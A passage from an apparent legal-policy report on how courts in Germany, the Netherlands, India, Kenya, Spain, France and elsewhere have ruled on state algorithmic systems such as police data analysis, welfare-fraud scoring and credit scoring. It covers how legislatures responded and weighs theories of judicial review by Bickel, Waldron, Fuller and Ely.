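| How often does the system fail, and for whom? | Independent measurements | Aadhaar: the judges accepted the agency's figure |
| What failure rate is tolerable? | A comparison with the alternative, and a choice about who bears the errors | Aadhaar: the judges split between accepting 0.232 per cent and accepting none |

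The last question is hard even with perfect data. False alerts from London's cameras are a very small share of the faces scanned but a much larger share of all alerts. The first rate matters to a shopper deciding whether to avoid the street, and the second to someone an officer has just stopped. Neither rate is enough to judge whether the cameras make too many mistakes, because that also depends on how many innocent people officers would stop without the cameras and how many mistaken stops are worth accepting for one arrest.

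India's judges faced the same difficulty, since the majority did not establish how many people had been refused rations under the old ration cards. Governments can run a comparison like the Jharkhand experiment before they commit to a system, but by the time a court hears the case, the system is often in use everywhere.

Legislators also tend to avoid setting a numerical standard for accuracy. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and providers to declare that level, but it sets no general minimum. A number would be hard to choose for systems as different as exam scoring and border control, and the people it disadvantaged could blame the legislature for choosing it.

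Judges can also avoid determining a system's error rate by asking whether the agency has measured its errors and what it does for the people affected. The Court of Appeal did this in the South Wales case, where it faulted the police for not checking the software properly for bias, without having to decide whether it was biased. But an agency can then produce a study that nobody in court examines, as happened with the London police's laboratory test.

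## Court orders, and what legislatures and agencies do next

After the Court of Appeal faulted South Wales Police for not checking its facial recognition software for bias, the force could correct its documents and resume using the cameras. Other courts have ended a system, let an unlawful one keep running for months, or ordered a ministry to hand over its code. The order determines what happens to people in the database right after the judgment and how much is left for the legislature to do.

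### Four kinds of order

| Order | Example | What it leaves to the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Voiding: the power ends | Hamburg's police data analysis, 2023 | A free choice between a narrower law and none |
| Temporary continuation: the power survives until a set date, often on conditions | Hesse's police data analysis, 2023 | A deadline, after which the power ends unless there is a new law |
| Reading down: the words stay, with a narrower meaning | The French Olympics law, 2023 | Nothing it has to do |
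| Disclosure: the agency must hand over information | BOSCO's source code, 2025 | The whole system, which keeps running |

Voiding a power causes the least trouble when nobody depends on it yet. Continuation protects a service that people already depend on, but it also favours the government that installed its system first. Reading down takes effect at once and needs no vote, but it makes the published text misleading. An official who reads only the Olympics law will not learn that a prefect must sometimes end an authorisation. A disclosure order has the least direct effect on the system, because someone must find a fault in what the agency hands over and then persuade the agency or another judge to act on it.

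### Hamburg and Hesse

In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the same defect in nearly identical clauses from Hamburg and Hesse but ordered different remedies. It voided Hamburg's clause, which the police there had never used. It let Hesse's stay in force until the state replaced it, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because Hesse's police relied on it thousands of times a year.

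For those seven and a half months, the Federal Constitutional Court set its own conditions:

- Specific facts had to suggest that someone had already committed a particularly serious crime, from a narrower list than the one in Hesse's clause.
- Officers had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state.
- They had to explain in writing, in each case, how it met these conditions and why the data was suitable.
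- They could not use data from bugged homes, hacked devices, phone taps, phone connection records, long-term observation, undercover officers or informants.

The conditions let Hesse keep predicting new crimes from past ones, a practice the judges had just found insufficient for so broad a power. The judges could tolerate this temporarily because they had excluded the most intrusive data, including lists of phones connected to a mast. They also wrote that the conditions did not predetermine the new law, so Hesse could choose a different combination of data and threshold.

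The order did not cover searches made to avert dangers that already exist, because the judges had rejected the complaint against the second half of the clause, which dealt with them, as inadmissible. According to figures Hesse gave at the hearing, these made up about 2,000 of the platform's 14,000 searches a year, and they could continue without the new conditions.

### A wave of new police laws

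Hesse passed a new clause in the summer of 2023, within the deadline. The judgment also prompted action by legislatures that had not been parties to the case. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle 2026) describes a wave of state and federal bills to give police the same kind of power, which Hesse, Hamburg and North Rhine-Westphalia had pioneered before the ruling.

The ruling against two laws led to many more such laws because the judges accepted the software and described the conditions under which a state may use it. A ministry could then draft a bill that met those conditions. According to Bäuerle, the court had also accepted the tool and asked for changes to the law in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on what security agencies may do with information.

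| Where | After the ruling | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Hesse | New clause in 2023, restrictions on AI lifted in December 2024 | Complaint of June 2024 pending |
| Bavaria | New power in July 2024 | Complaint of July 2025 pending |
| North Rhine-Westphalia | Extensive amendments in late 2025 | Court declined the complaint of October 2022 in February 2026 |
| Baden-Württemberg | Contract with Palantir first, then a bill | Police use planned from the second quarter of 2026 |
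| Thuringia | Draft law in 2026 | Experts consulted in 2026 |
| Federal police forces and prosecutors | Bills in 2026 | Drafts still under debate in September 2026 |

The Bavarian police used their version of Palantir's platform for at least a year without a legal basis, according to GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis*. The state then added Article 61a to its police law. GFF's complaint (2025) is dated 23 July 2025, exactly a year after the amending act. It relies on informational self-determination, the secrecy of telecommunications, the protection of the home and the right to go to court.

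North Rhine-Westphalia's case ended without a ruling on whether its law was valid. GFF complained in October 2022, the state rewrote the law more than three years later, and in February 2026 the judges declined to hear the complaint. The police may still use Gotham under the new text. The complainants probably helped to bring about the amendments, but anyone who thinks the new rules are still too broad has to file a new complaint. A legislature can therefore avoid a defeat by amending a law shortly before judgment, and the court then loses a chance to clarify the standard for every other state.

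Baden-Württemberg bought Palantir's police software before it had a law authorising its use. The interior ministry signed the contract in March 2025 to secure a price that would otherwise have doubled, according to heise online's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir*. The software costs about 25 million euros, and the contract has no exit clause. The police law was still a draft when GFF commented on it that August. The Landtag Baden-Württemberg's bill put the yearly cost of its new powers at roughly 10 million euros and also created a legal basis for developing and training software on police data. Members of parliament could still refuse or narrow the power, but they knew the state would have to pay for the software anyway.

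Opposition has been uneven. According to *Schlagwort*, an index of reports by the news site netzpolitik.org, the expert witnesses heard by Saxony-Anhalt's parliament rejected the state's bill, and the coalition partner of Saxony's interior minister opposed buying Palantir's software. In Thuringia, the campaign group Digitalcourage (2026) objected to a draft that would combine data analysis, software that monitors people's behavior on camera, and face searches on the open internet.

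The previous federal government could not agree on a law, according to Humanistische Union's *Lex Palantir gefährdet Grundrechte*, which announced joint criticism by thirteen organisations. The next government introduced several bills in 2026. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (2026) cites the continuing threat from terrorist groups such as Islamic State to justify new police powers. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026) would let investigators match faces and other biometric data against the internet and analyse data across separate criminal cases.

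### Did the new laws meet the court's conditions?

Legislatures have mostly complied in form. Hesse met its deadline, the states have put the power into statutes, and legislators now exclude some of the most sensitive data. It is much more doubtful that the statutes are narrow enough, and most German specialists who have written about them think they are not.

The court accepts a lower threshold if the law limits data and methods, but legislators have made little use of this option. Bergemann and Kinz (2026), in *Die Analyse vergisst nichts*, find this hard to understand, since choosing which databases to include is the most direct way to make a search less intrusive. One likely reason is that police want the platform to find connections nobody thought to look for, and these are most likely to turn up in data that a narrow law would leave out.

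GFF objects that Hesse's legislature left essential rules to the police. The judges had expressly allowed an agency to settle details if it publishes them, which weakens the objection. The objection is stronger if those details include which data the platform searches, because the statute itself has to limit that. Hesse's decision in December 2024 to lift its restrictions on AI looks worse than the delegation to the police, since the judges had treated self-learning systems as a reason for stricter conditions.

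The federal drafts repeat one of Hesse's mistakes by relying on the list of offences for which police may tap phones. GFF (2026) points out that an April draft on biometric internet searches would have covered any offence "of considerable significance", with the same list as its main example. The Constitutional Court had held in June 2025 that many offences on that list are not particularly serious crimes. The draft excluded data from bugged homes and hacked devices, and it required police to delete the data afterwards. But a judge would have had to approve a search only if the police used a provider outside the EU, and nobody would have had to tell the people concerned.

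The criminal-procedure bill has similar gaps. *Der Staat als digitaler Vasall* (Brüning, 2026) criticises its low thresholds and the lack of a judge's approval for the new searches. *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* (Rohrbach, 2026) finds that the federal bills leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal remedies largely unanswered. These critics write from a civil-liberties perspective, but Kristin Pfeffer, who teaches law at Hamburg's police college, also has doubts. In *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (2026), she writes that the constitutional limits are still unsettled on many points. She also argues that the analysis tools usually count as high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. EU legislators have postponed the Act's duties for such systems.

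A more fundamental objection could defeat even a carefully drafted threshold. The 2023 judgment mainly concerned the moment when an officer starts a search. Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the serious interference begins earlier, when the police permanently merge the files of suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders into one pool. On this view, the laws are unconstitutional because they set no time limits for that pool and no conditions for adding files to it. The Chaos Computer Club gave the judges technical support for this argument in the second Hesse case. It explained that the software builds its own database for searches and re-evaluates the data automatically whenever the system changes, without any police reason to do so.

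The court will probably resolve more in the two pending complaints than it did in the first judgment. If the judges accept Botta's argument, many of the new statutes will need rewriting. If they approve Hesse's revised clause, the other states will have little reason to be more careful than Hesse.

### The Netherlands, India and Kenya

In April 2020, Dutch ministers announced that they would not appeal against the SyRI judgment. The same month, they sent parliament a bill on data-sharing partnerships, which opponents nicknamed "Super SyRI". In 2021, the data protection authority urged the Senate to reject the bill. The Senate approved it in June 2024, and it took effect in March 2025.

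The act names four partnerships, which deal with financial crime, unexplained wealth, organised crime, and people with combined care and safety problems. Each must have a committee that advises on whether its data processing is lawful. This partly meets the district court's objection that nobody independent reviewed SyRI projects beforehand, although the committee, unlike a judge, cannot stop a project. The new partnerships also serve purposes other than SyRI's search for welfare fraud, so the SyRI ruling does not settle whether they are lawful, which would take a new lawsuit to decide.

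The Indian government used the majority's reasoning in the Aadhaar case to restore much of what the judges had removed. An emergency ordinance in March 2019 and an act that July supplied the law the judges had found missing, and let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed. Rules issued in January 2025 let private firms apply to use Aadhaar identity checks for purposes such as travel, hospitality and online shopping.

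The 2019 act also let a more senior official release a person's data for national security, still without involving a judge, though the court had suggested it. None of these countries has a clearer case of working around a ruling. On data protection, the judges had only made a recommendation. Parliament passed a law in August 2023, the government issued the rules in November 2025, and organisations got another eighteen months to comply with most of them.

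In October 2020, nine months after the High Court halted Kenya's biometric register, Huduma Namba, the government issued regulations, and it launched the cards the following month. Judges quashed the launch because the government had not done a privacy assessment. The government then had to do one and could not argue that regulations were enough. A new government dropped Huduma Namba and introduced a successor, Maisha Namba, in 2023. Judges suspended it in December 2023 and again in July 2024, but each suspension ended within three months. The rulings have improved the procedure more than they have changed the government's plans.

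### What happened to BOSCO and to the French cameras

When Spain tightened the rules for its electricity discount, existing recipients had to apply again by the end of 2018, and a computer program called BOSCO checked their applications. About 1.5 million households got the discount, compared with 2.4 million before and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria, according to FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code*. The gap is a good reason to examine BOSCO, but it doesn't measure how many people the program wrongly refused, because many households may never have applied.

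The Supreme Court's order entitles Civio to the code but does not reopen any refused applications. If Civio finds a mistake, the ministry can correct it for future applicants, but those it turned away in 2019 would have to apply again or sue. The order also applies only to this program. FSFE, which campaigns for free software, contrasts the Spanish case with a Dutch one in which a volunteer requested the code of an app that streams parliamentary debates and lost. The Spanish court's reasoning would not have helped the volunteer much, because the streaming app is not used to decide who gets a benefit.

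France's video-surveillance trial for the Olympics ended on 31 March 2025, the date set by the 2023 law. Legislators had tried to extend it through an article in a bill on public transport safety. On 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the article because it had no link, even an indirect one, to the bill as first introduced. Requiring such a link stops governments from attaching unrelated measures to a bill late in the process. The Council did not rule on the substance of the extension, so the government could still propose it in a more suitable bill.

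The government did so in a public-order bill in 2026, but this time the National Assembly's law committee deleted the article, adopting a Socialist amendment on 18 June. The full chamber could still restore it. *Amendement N°CL318* (Vicot, Saulignac and colleagues, 2026) says evaluations had shown that the software was plainly ineffective. The official evaluation was more mixed, with the software detecting people in closed areas fairly well and abandoned objects badly. The amendment also quotes a warning that bears on the Council's requirement of human control: because the system records every alert, an officer who ignores one may have to justify it later, and so has a reason to agree with the system.

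The expiry date in the original law limited the trial more than either ruling did, because it forced the government to seek approval again and account for the results.

### SCHUFA and the right to know one's score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, argued that it only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in December 2023. As the law firm Heuking (2026) summarises the ruling, producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender relies decisively on it, so Article 22 prohibits the scoring unless an exception applies. The judges wanted to close a gap, since the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would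 otherwise not have had to.

In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a refused mobile-phone contract, the Court of Justice added that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data. German civil courts mostly ruled as before. Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, argues that judges kept their old positions on credit scoring and found new arguments for them. Tokson found little open resistance to *Carpenter* in American lower courts, but a court can also resist a ruling by citing it respectfully and giving it almost no effect.

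On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases, decided four claims against the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had already given the claimants their scores, their ratings and the types of data it had used, with the default risk attached to each (Schebitz, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, 2026). They also wanted to know how the scoring method worked. An appeal court in Dresden had ruled largely in their favour, but the Federal Court partly set aside its judgments and sent the cases back to Dresden to be reheard (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

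The lawyer Beata Hubrig explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026) that people can demand the details only after a score has had real consequences for a contract. The judges presume that the score caused a refusal if the refusal came shortly after SCHUFA sent the score, so a rejected customer doesn't need the bank's internal files to prove the link. Hubrig welcomes the presumption but thinks the ruling turns a right to know into a way to limit damage after the event.

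Four weeks later, a new section of Germany's data protection act, § 37a, took effect. The Bundestag had added it in April through the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026). The section exempts scoring from the general prohibition, subject to conditions.

| | GDPR, as the Federal Court of Justice reads it | § 37a |
|---|---|---|
| Who can ask how criteria are weighted | People for whom a score had real consequences | Anyone with a score |
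| What they must show | A refusal soon after the score | Nothing |
| What they learn | How the score came about | The data and criteria used, the weight of the most influential ones, how much the score means, and who received it |
| Which scores | Automated decisions of any kind | Scores for decisions about contracts, and credit agencies' scores |

The German parliament has been more generous than the German judges to most people with a SCHUFA score. The October ruling still matters for scores outside § 37a, such as a public authority's estimate of who might commit fraud. § 37a also forbids the use of age, sex, name, address, social-media data and bank-account transactions, and gives people a right to a human decision. Bitkom (2026), the digital industry's association, supports the aim of legal certainty but says that the complete ban on address and account data endangers established ways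 of preventing fraud.

EU legislators can also limit the effect of the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling, because it interprets a statute that a majority can change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to make clear that a company may use a machine to decide about a contract even if a person could have made the decision. If legislators agree, producing a score will still count as a decision, but companies will find it much easier to justify.

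### How long statutes last

American bans on facial recognition have sometimes been short-lived for the same reason. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the technology unless the legislature expressly authorised it, which it did from July 2022, a year after the ban began. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 and allowed it for violent crimes in July 2022, when the city was worried about rising violence. Vermont kept its 2020 ban but soon added an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation. Boston and Portland, Oregon, still had their bans after five years.

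A loosened ban can still be stricter than anything a court has ordered. Virginia's 2022 law requires software that scored at least 98 per cent for accuracy in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups, and does not allow an arrest based on a match alone. The New Orleans rules were less effective in practice. *The Washington Post* reported in 2025 that officers had received live alerts for about two years from a privately run network of face-matching cameras, which the rules did not allow.

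Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, and to give rejected people reasons and a chance to appeal. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but in August 2025, after months of pressure from industry and doubts from the governor who had signed it, legislators delayed it until the end of June 2026.

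Legislators cannot treat a constitutional ruling this way. To remove the German threshold for police data analysis, they would have to amend the Basic Law, which takes two-thirds majorities in both federal chambers. Even an amendment could not override the guarantee of human dignity, from which the judges partly derived the right that the threshold protects. No such attempt is under way, and state governments have obtained the software without an amendment.

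## Whether judges should make AI policy

Germany's state parliaments cannot repeal the constitutional threshold for police data analysis, and the judges who set it do not stand for election. Legal scholars have argued for decades about whether a democracy should accept rules made this way. Most were thinking of abortion, segregation or labour laws, so the AI cases test their arguments in a new area.

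### Bickel's difficulty and Waldron's objections

In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), the American legal scholar Alexander Bickel argued that a court thwarts the elected representatives of living people when it voids a statute. He called this problem the "counter-majoritarian difficulty". Bickel defended judicial review and admitted that legislatures represent the majority imperfectly, but he still thought it "a deviant institution in the American democracy".

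In *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, the legal philosopher Waldron (2006) gives two reasons why courts should not have the final say over legislation on rights. The first concerns results. Judges have to argue about precedents and the wording of a text, which distracts them from the moral question. By contrast, when British MPs debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty in the 1960s, they could discuss the issues themselves. The second concerns who decides. Judges disagree about rights just as citizens do, and they also settle the matter by majority vote, but among far fewer people. Waldron calls leaving the decision to them "a rather insulting form of disenfranchisement".

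The AI cases give his point about distraction mixed support. In *Chatrie*, the US Supreme Court focused on whether obtaining two hours of phone location data counts as a "search". A legislature would have gone straight to when police may examine the movements of everyone near a crime, a question the justices sent back. German judges came much closer to the real issue because they had to ask, under the proportionality test, how much the software reveals and what danger justifies using it.

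Waldron's argument assumes that a society has a fairly elected legislature and a court system, both in reasonable working order, and that most people, including officials, take rights seriously and disagree about them in good faith. If any of these conditions fails, the argument may fail too, but that alone does not justify leaving the decision to judges, who may be as prejudiced as the legislators.

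Waldron's argument for respecting a legislature's decisions may not apply to India's Aadhaar Act. He includes a second chamber among the safeguards that make those decisions deserve respect, but the government sidelined India's second chamber by passing the act as a money bill. Justice Chandrachud's objection to this defended parliamentary procedure, so it is easier to reconcile with Waldron's views than a ruling that the act invades privacy.

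He also limits his argument to the review of legislation. He thinks almost everyone accepts that courts may make officials act within the law. The rulings on facial recognition in South Wales and on the Russian protester Glukhin mostly concerned what officials had done, so his argument barely applies to them. It applies fully to the review of the German police laws. Waldron thinks a body that reviews laws before they take effect, such as France's Constitutional Council, resembles an extra chamber of parliament more than a court, but he adds that the objection to its being unelected may be much the same as for a court.

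He concedes that the line is hard to draw when officials rely on an old or vague statute, as they often do with AI. The hypothetical housing agency relied on the words "verify claims by suitable means" to stop payments. If a court refuses to stretch that phrase, it overrules the agency but leaves parliament free to grant the power explicitly.

### Rights as limits on majorities

The main reply to Bickel is that a majority has no claim to obedience from people it does not respect. Waldron attributes the best version of this reply to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that majority voting is legitimate only among people who treat one another with equal concern. A court that correctly enforces a right securing that concern therefore makes a country more democratic. Dworkin accepted that a wrong ruling does as much damage as a wrong statute. Waldron answers that no society is correct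 about every right, and that a majority may decide as long as people try in good faith to work out what rights others have.

Other defenders of judicial review borrow an idea from criminal law, which accepts that some guilty people will go free because convicting the innocent is worse. If violating a right is likewise worse than protecting it too much, a society should want both a legislature and a court to be able to block a violation. This argument fits the housing agency well. If judges protect the night cleaner too generously, the state loses some money it may not recover, but if they protect the cleaner too little, the cleaner can lose a home.

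Erring on the side of privacy works less well when both sides can point to a right. Hesse's legislators cited ten murders that police had failed to connect. The French ban on social networks was meant to protect children, and the Indian court's majority weighed privacy against the right to food. In such cases, erring in either direction may leave someone's right with too little protection.

### When the alternative is a police policy

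Bickel and Waldron compare a court's ruling with a statute, but in many AI cases there is no statute. In 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected watchlist rules that South Wales Police had written and Parliament had never voted on.

In the 2026 London case, the High Court said it held back because it was not responsible for "making political, social or economic choices". Bernard Keenan, who lectures on technology and human rights law at University College London, told Ball that this position was defensible in strict legal terms but frustrating. If a court is not the place for campaigners' wider concerns, he asked, "where is?" When judges hold back in such a case, the police make the choice, at least until parliament acts.

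American geofence warrants followed a similar pattern. If the justices in *Chatrie* had left the matter to legislatures, as Justice Alito preferred, the procedure that Google and law enforcement officials devised would have stayed in place unless a legislature acted.

This comparison does not always favour judges, because Parliament's silence can be a choice. British MPs know about the cameras, could pass a law about them, and may be content to leave the matter to the police. But their silence is weak evidence that they consent, since MPs who never vote on the cameras never have to defend them to constituents. The comparison is also much weaker where a legislature has acted, as France's did on social networks.

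What a court asks for also matters. The Court of Appeal let the police keep writing the rules. German and French constitutional judges sent the task to parliament, which added to the legislature's work but also gave voters more control over the police.

### Fuller's spider web

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, the American legal theorist Fuller (1978) objects on practical grounds. He argues that courts are distinctive because the people affected take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments, but that some problems make this participation meaningless because every possible answer shifts many other things. Fuller calls these problems "polycentric" and compares them to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others.

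One example is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. Whether a museum wants the Cézanne depends on whether it gets the Renoir, so lawyers cannot argue about one painting at a time. Another is a court that sets prices. A rise in the price of aluminium changes the demand for many kinds of steel and plastic, and a rise of four cents affects different people from a rise of three. Many people are affected, and the judge cannot know which of them to hear before knowing what the price will be.

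Suppose the court in the housing case orders an officer to review each of the program's 12,000 yearly flags before a payment stops. At three hours each, the reviews would take 36,000 hours a year, or the work of more than 22 full-time officers. If the agency takes those officers from the team that handles new claims, applicants, who are not parties to the case, will wait longer for their first payment. If it instead raises the cutoff score to reduce the number of flags, it will miss more overpayments.

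Fuller's objection is strongest where judges divide a burden among many people, as Brazil's judges did when they wrote liability rules for platforms. It would be just as strong against a court that chose the match threshold for a police camera. It has little force against the order to release the code of BOSCO, Spain's electricity-discount program, because that dispute was essentially between one requester and one ministry. It also has little force against a rule that the state must give notice before it takes someone's money.

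As Fuller acknowledges, almost every case has some polycentric element, and judges can handle much of it if they treat precedents as open to revision. American judges did this with phone location data in *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, although lower courts had to guess for the eight years between the two decisions.

In Fuller's view, only managers and contracts can solve a thoroughly polycentric problem. A manager can adjust a camera's threshold every week, whereas a statute that fixed it at 0.64 might soon be out of date. Fuller's reasoning therefore supports leaving such numbers to the agency rather than to judges or the legislature. Under that reasoning, a court could still require the agency to publish its reasons for choosing them, which would allow outside scrutiny without making a judge pick the number.

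### Ely and the groups that lose

The American scholar John Hart Ely made the most influential defence of judicial review on democratic grounds. His *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978) compares a judge to a referee, who steps in when one team has an unfair advantage, not when the wrong team has scored. The political process can fail when people in power block the routes by which others could replace them, or when a majority keeps favouring itself at the expense of a minority. The idea grew out of a 1938 footnote in which the US Supreme Court suggested that laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities" might need closer scrutiny.

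Ely proposes tying the interests of the weak to those of the strong. He points to the rule that a US state may not tax goods from other states more heavily than local ones. Outsiders cannot vote in that state, but local manufacturers can, and they will resist a tax they also have to pay.

SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, did not tie the interests of powerful voters to those of the people it scored, because voters in wealthy suburbs had nothing to fear from its risk model. If the law had required the same model to examine the tax deductions of the self-employed, more people with influence would have asked how it worked. Ely's approach would let parliament score people for fraud, but judges would closely examine a scheme that scored only those with little political power.

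Ely's argument also applies to watchlists. He sees the US rule that a magistrate must approve a search as partly a response to "low visibility discretion". Officers decide out of public view whose lives to disrupt, and a person's social standing may influence them. Police have the same kind of discretion when they choose names for a watchlist and streets for a camera. The cameras scan everyone who walks past, so ordinary commuters have some reason to object. But the people stopped by mistake are those who resemble someone on the list and live or work near the cameras.

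Not every group that loses in politics deserves a court's protection. People wanted by the courts, for example, are a minority, but the public has good reason to look for them. Waldron reserves the word "insular" for groups that share too few interests with others to form alliances. Benefit claimants as a whole do not fit this description well, because many voters are pensioners or may one day lose a job. Kenya's Nubians, who often struggle to obtain the identity papers that the new register required, fit it much better.

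Ely's theory also depends on judges protecting vulnerable groups better than politicians do. In *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, Doerfler and Moyn (2022) find almost no basis for that assumption. The US Supreme Court has repeatedly struck down laws that Congress passed to protect rights. Judges are also more willing to stop the state from acting than to make it provide something, and they often share the politics of the officials they are supposed to check. Doerfler and Moyn conclude that vulnerable groups do better when legislatures hold the power.

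The Aadhaar judgment supports the case against judges making AI policy, because it did more for bank customers than for people who depend on subsidised grain. Politicians have also sometimes done more than judges. Poland's parliament abolished the profiling of unemployed people, although the Constitutional Tribunal had not required it to, and the mayor of Rotterdam ended a SyRI project before any court had ruled.

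Other cases support a role for judges. Michigan's highest court let people sue for compensation after the state had wrongly accused them of fraud. A district court stopped SyRI nationally, which no legislature had done, and Poland's parliament acted only after the court had ruled. The record shows that judges sometimes protect people whom politicians had left exposed for years, but it doesn't support the general claim that judges protect weak groups better than politicians do.

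The Glukhin case is the clearest example of Ely's other kind of failure, in which those in power obstruct their opponents. A Russian court fined Glukhin for a peaceful protest, but judges in Strasbourg ruled in his favour. Doerfler and Moyn would expect this, since judges abroad have less reason to side with the government in power.

### Dialogue and the last word

In *The Charter Dialogue between Courts and Legislatures*, Hogg and Bushell (1997) argue that courts take less power from legislatures than both sides of this dispute assume. They examined 65 cases in which judges had struck down a law under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Legislatures responded in 52 of them, 39 times within two years. They amended the law in 44 cases and repealed it in seven. Judges had usually accepted the law's aim but objected that it restricted a right more than necessary, so the legislature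 could try again.

The example closest to AI is secret recording. In 1990 the Supreme Court of Canada held that police could not use hidden recording equipment without a warrant. Parliament created a procedure for such warrants in 1993, so police could keep using the technique with a judge's approval.

Hogg and Bushell count any legislative action as dialogue, including a repeal or a change made before the final judgment. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Dialogue Theory* (2019) reports the criticism that the exchange is one-sided, because redrafted laws often pursue the same objective and lawmakers seem not to have listened. Hogg and Bushell think it is good that the objective survives, because the voters' policy then prevails. The better test is whether the new law gives the right at stake more weight than the old one did. By that test, the German police laws passed since 2023 are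 a doubtful success, and India's 2019 amendments to the Aadhaar Act do poorly.

Dialogue also needs a legislature that replies. Hogg and Bushell note that a challenge to police conduct often starts no dialogue, because the court strikes down no statute. After the South Wales ruling, the police rather than the legislature responded, by correcting their own documents. Dixon, in *The Supreme Court of Canada, Charter Dialogue, and Deference*, sees dialogue as a middle way between the supremacy of courts and that of legislatures, and values the courts' ability to clear blockages in the legislative process. Brazil's missing law on automation, which Congress had owed workers since 1988, is a clear example of such a blockage. The Supreme Federal Court set a deadline for the law, but that does not give it the majority it has lacked in Congress.

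Some countries guarantee the legislature the last word. Under the United Kingdom's Human Rights Act, judges may declare a statute incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The statute stays in force, and a minister may use a faster procedure to change it. In New Zealand, judges may strain to interpret a statute in a way that respects rights, but may not refuse to apply it. In Canada, a legislature can shield a law from several Charter rights for five years at a time by stating that it applies "notwithstanding" them. Quebec used this power in 1988 to keep a ban on outdoor signs in languages other than French, then relaxed the ban in 1993 as the five years ended.

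Canadian legislatures rarely use their power to override court rulings on rights, so Waldron treats Canada's system as strong judicial review. He explains that using the override makes a legislature appear to reject a right when it really disagrees with the judges about what the right requires. A parliament that overrode a ruling on face scans would have to declare that its law applied notwithstanding the protection against unreasonable searches, even if its members sincerely thought the scans reasonable.

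Weak review largely answers Bickel's objection, but the person who wins the case may gain very little. A British declaration of incompatibility does not bind the parties, so if a statute clearly told the housing agency to stop payments on a high score, the night cleaner could win and still go without money until parliament acted. Weak review also protects only what parliament has enacted. South Wales Police had only its own documents to support its use of the cameras, so the Court of Appeal could declare that use unlawful outright. Parliament can protect police cameras from such a ruling only by passing a law about them.

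### How much each kind of ruling takes

The objections to judge-made policy depend heavily on the type of ruling. The table runs from the least intrusive to the most.

| Kind of ruling | Example | What it takes from the legislature |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding a statute | Poland's profiles of the unemployed, 2018 | Time on its agenda; the power it removes belonged to a ministry |
| Setting conditions for a statute | German police data analysis, 2023 | The broadest version of the power |
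| Writing a rule | Brazil's platform liability, 2025 | The first choice among several solutions |
| Voiding a law that regulates technology | France's ban on social networks for under-15s, 2026 | The policy itself, unless a narrower law passes |

Bickel's objection barely applies when a court demands a statute, because the ruling makes elected representatives decide something that officials had decided for them. Fuller's objection applies most when a court writes the rule itself. Rulings that set conditions for a law fall between these two, and more detailed conditions are not always more intrusive. A short ruling gives parliament more freedom, but it also makes parliament's next law more likely to be struck down. After a court struck down the search powers in Canada's tax law, parliament rewrote them. The Supreme Court rejected the new version because it gave judges no discretion to refuse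 a warrant, and parliament had to amend the law again.

What a legislature can do after a court strikes down its law depends on the court's reason. French judges accepted the aim of protecting children, so parliament can try again with a narrower ban. Hogg and Bushell list rejection of a law's aim among the few situations where the court does have the last word. The majority opinion in *Moody* comes close to rejecting the aim. If a state may not change a platform's feed merely because it wants a different balance of views, redrafting cannot save a law with that purpose.

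### Power outside the state

Most of these arguments assume that the power that needs limiting belongs to the state. Recent European scholars, who often describe their field as digital constitutionalism, doubt that limiting state power is enough. Pollicino (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rule of Law*, argues that AI changes where power lies, because systems that rank, filter and summarise information influence what people can know and therefore what they can challenge. For example, Italian publishers complained to the communications regulator in October 2025 that readers who see the AI summary above Google's search results no longer click through to the sources.

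Pollicino wants to turn the rule of law into requirements that engineers build into a system. The system should give reasons that match the legal criteria and keep records that allow a review. The people who oversee it must be able to intervene in practice, which a formal promise of a human "in the loop" does not ensure. French, Dutch and Spanish judges have demanded several of these things from public agencies. But courts usually review a system after it is built, so regulators and designers would have to do most of this work, and legislatures would have to require it.

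Doerfler and Moyn's doubts about Ely also apply here. They argue that American courts have come to entrench the power of the wealthy, and a constitution that reaches private companies can also protect those companies. Pollicino sees the ranking of information as a form of power that the law should restrain, while five US justices saw much of it as expression protected from state interference. Extending constitutional law to platforms and chatbots leaves judges to choose between these views, and in the United States they have so far favoured the companies.
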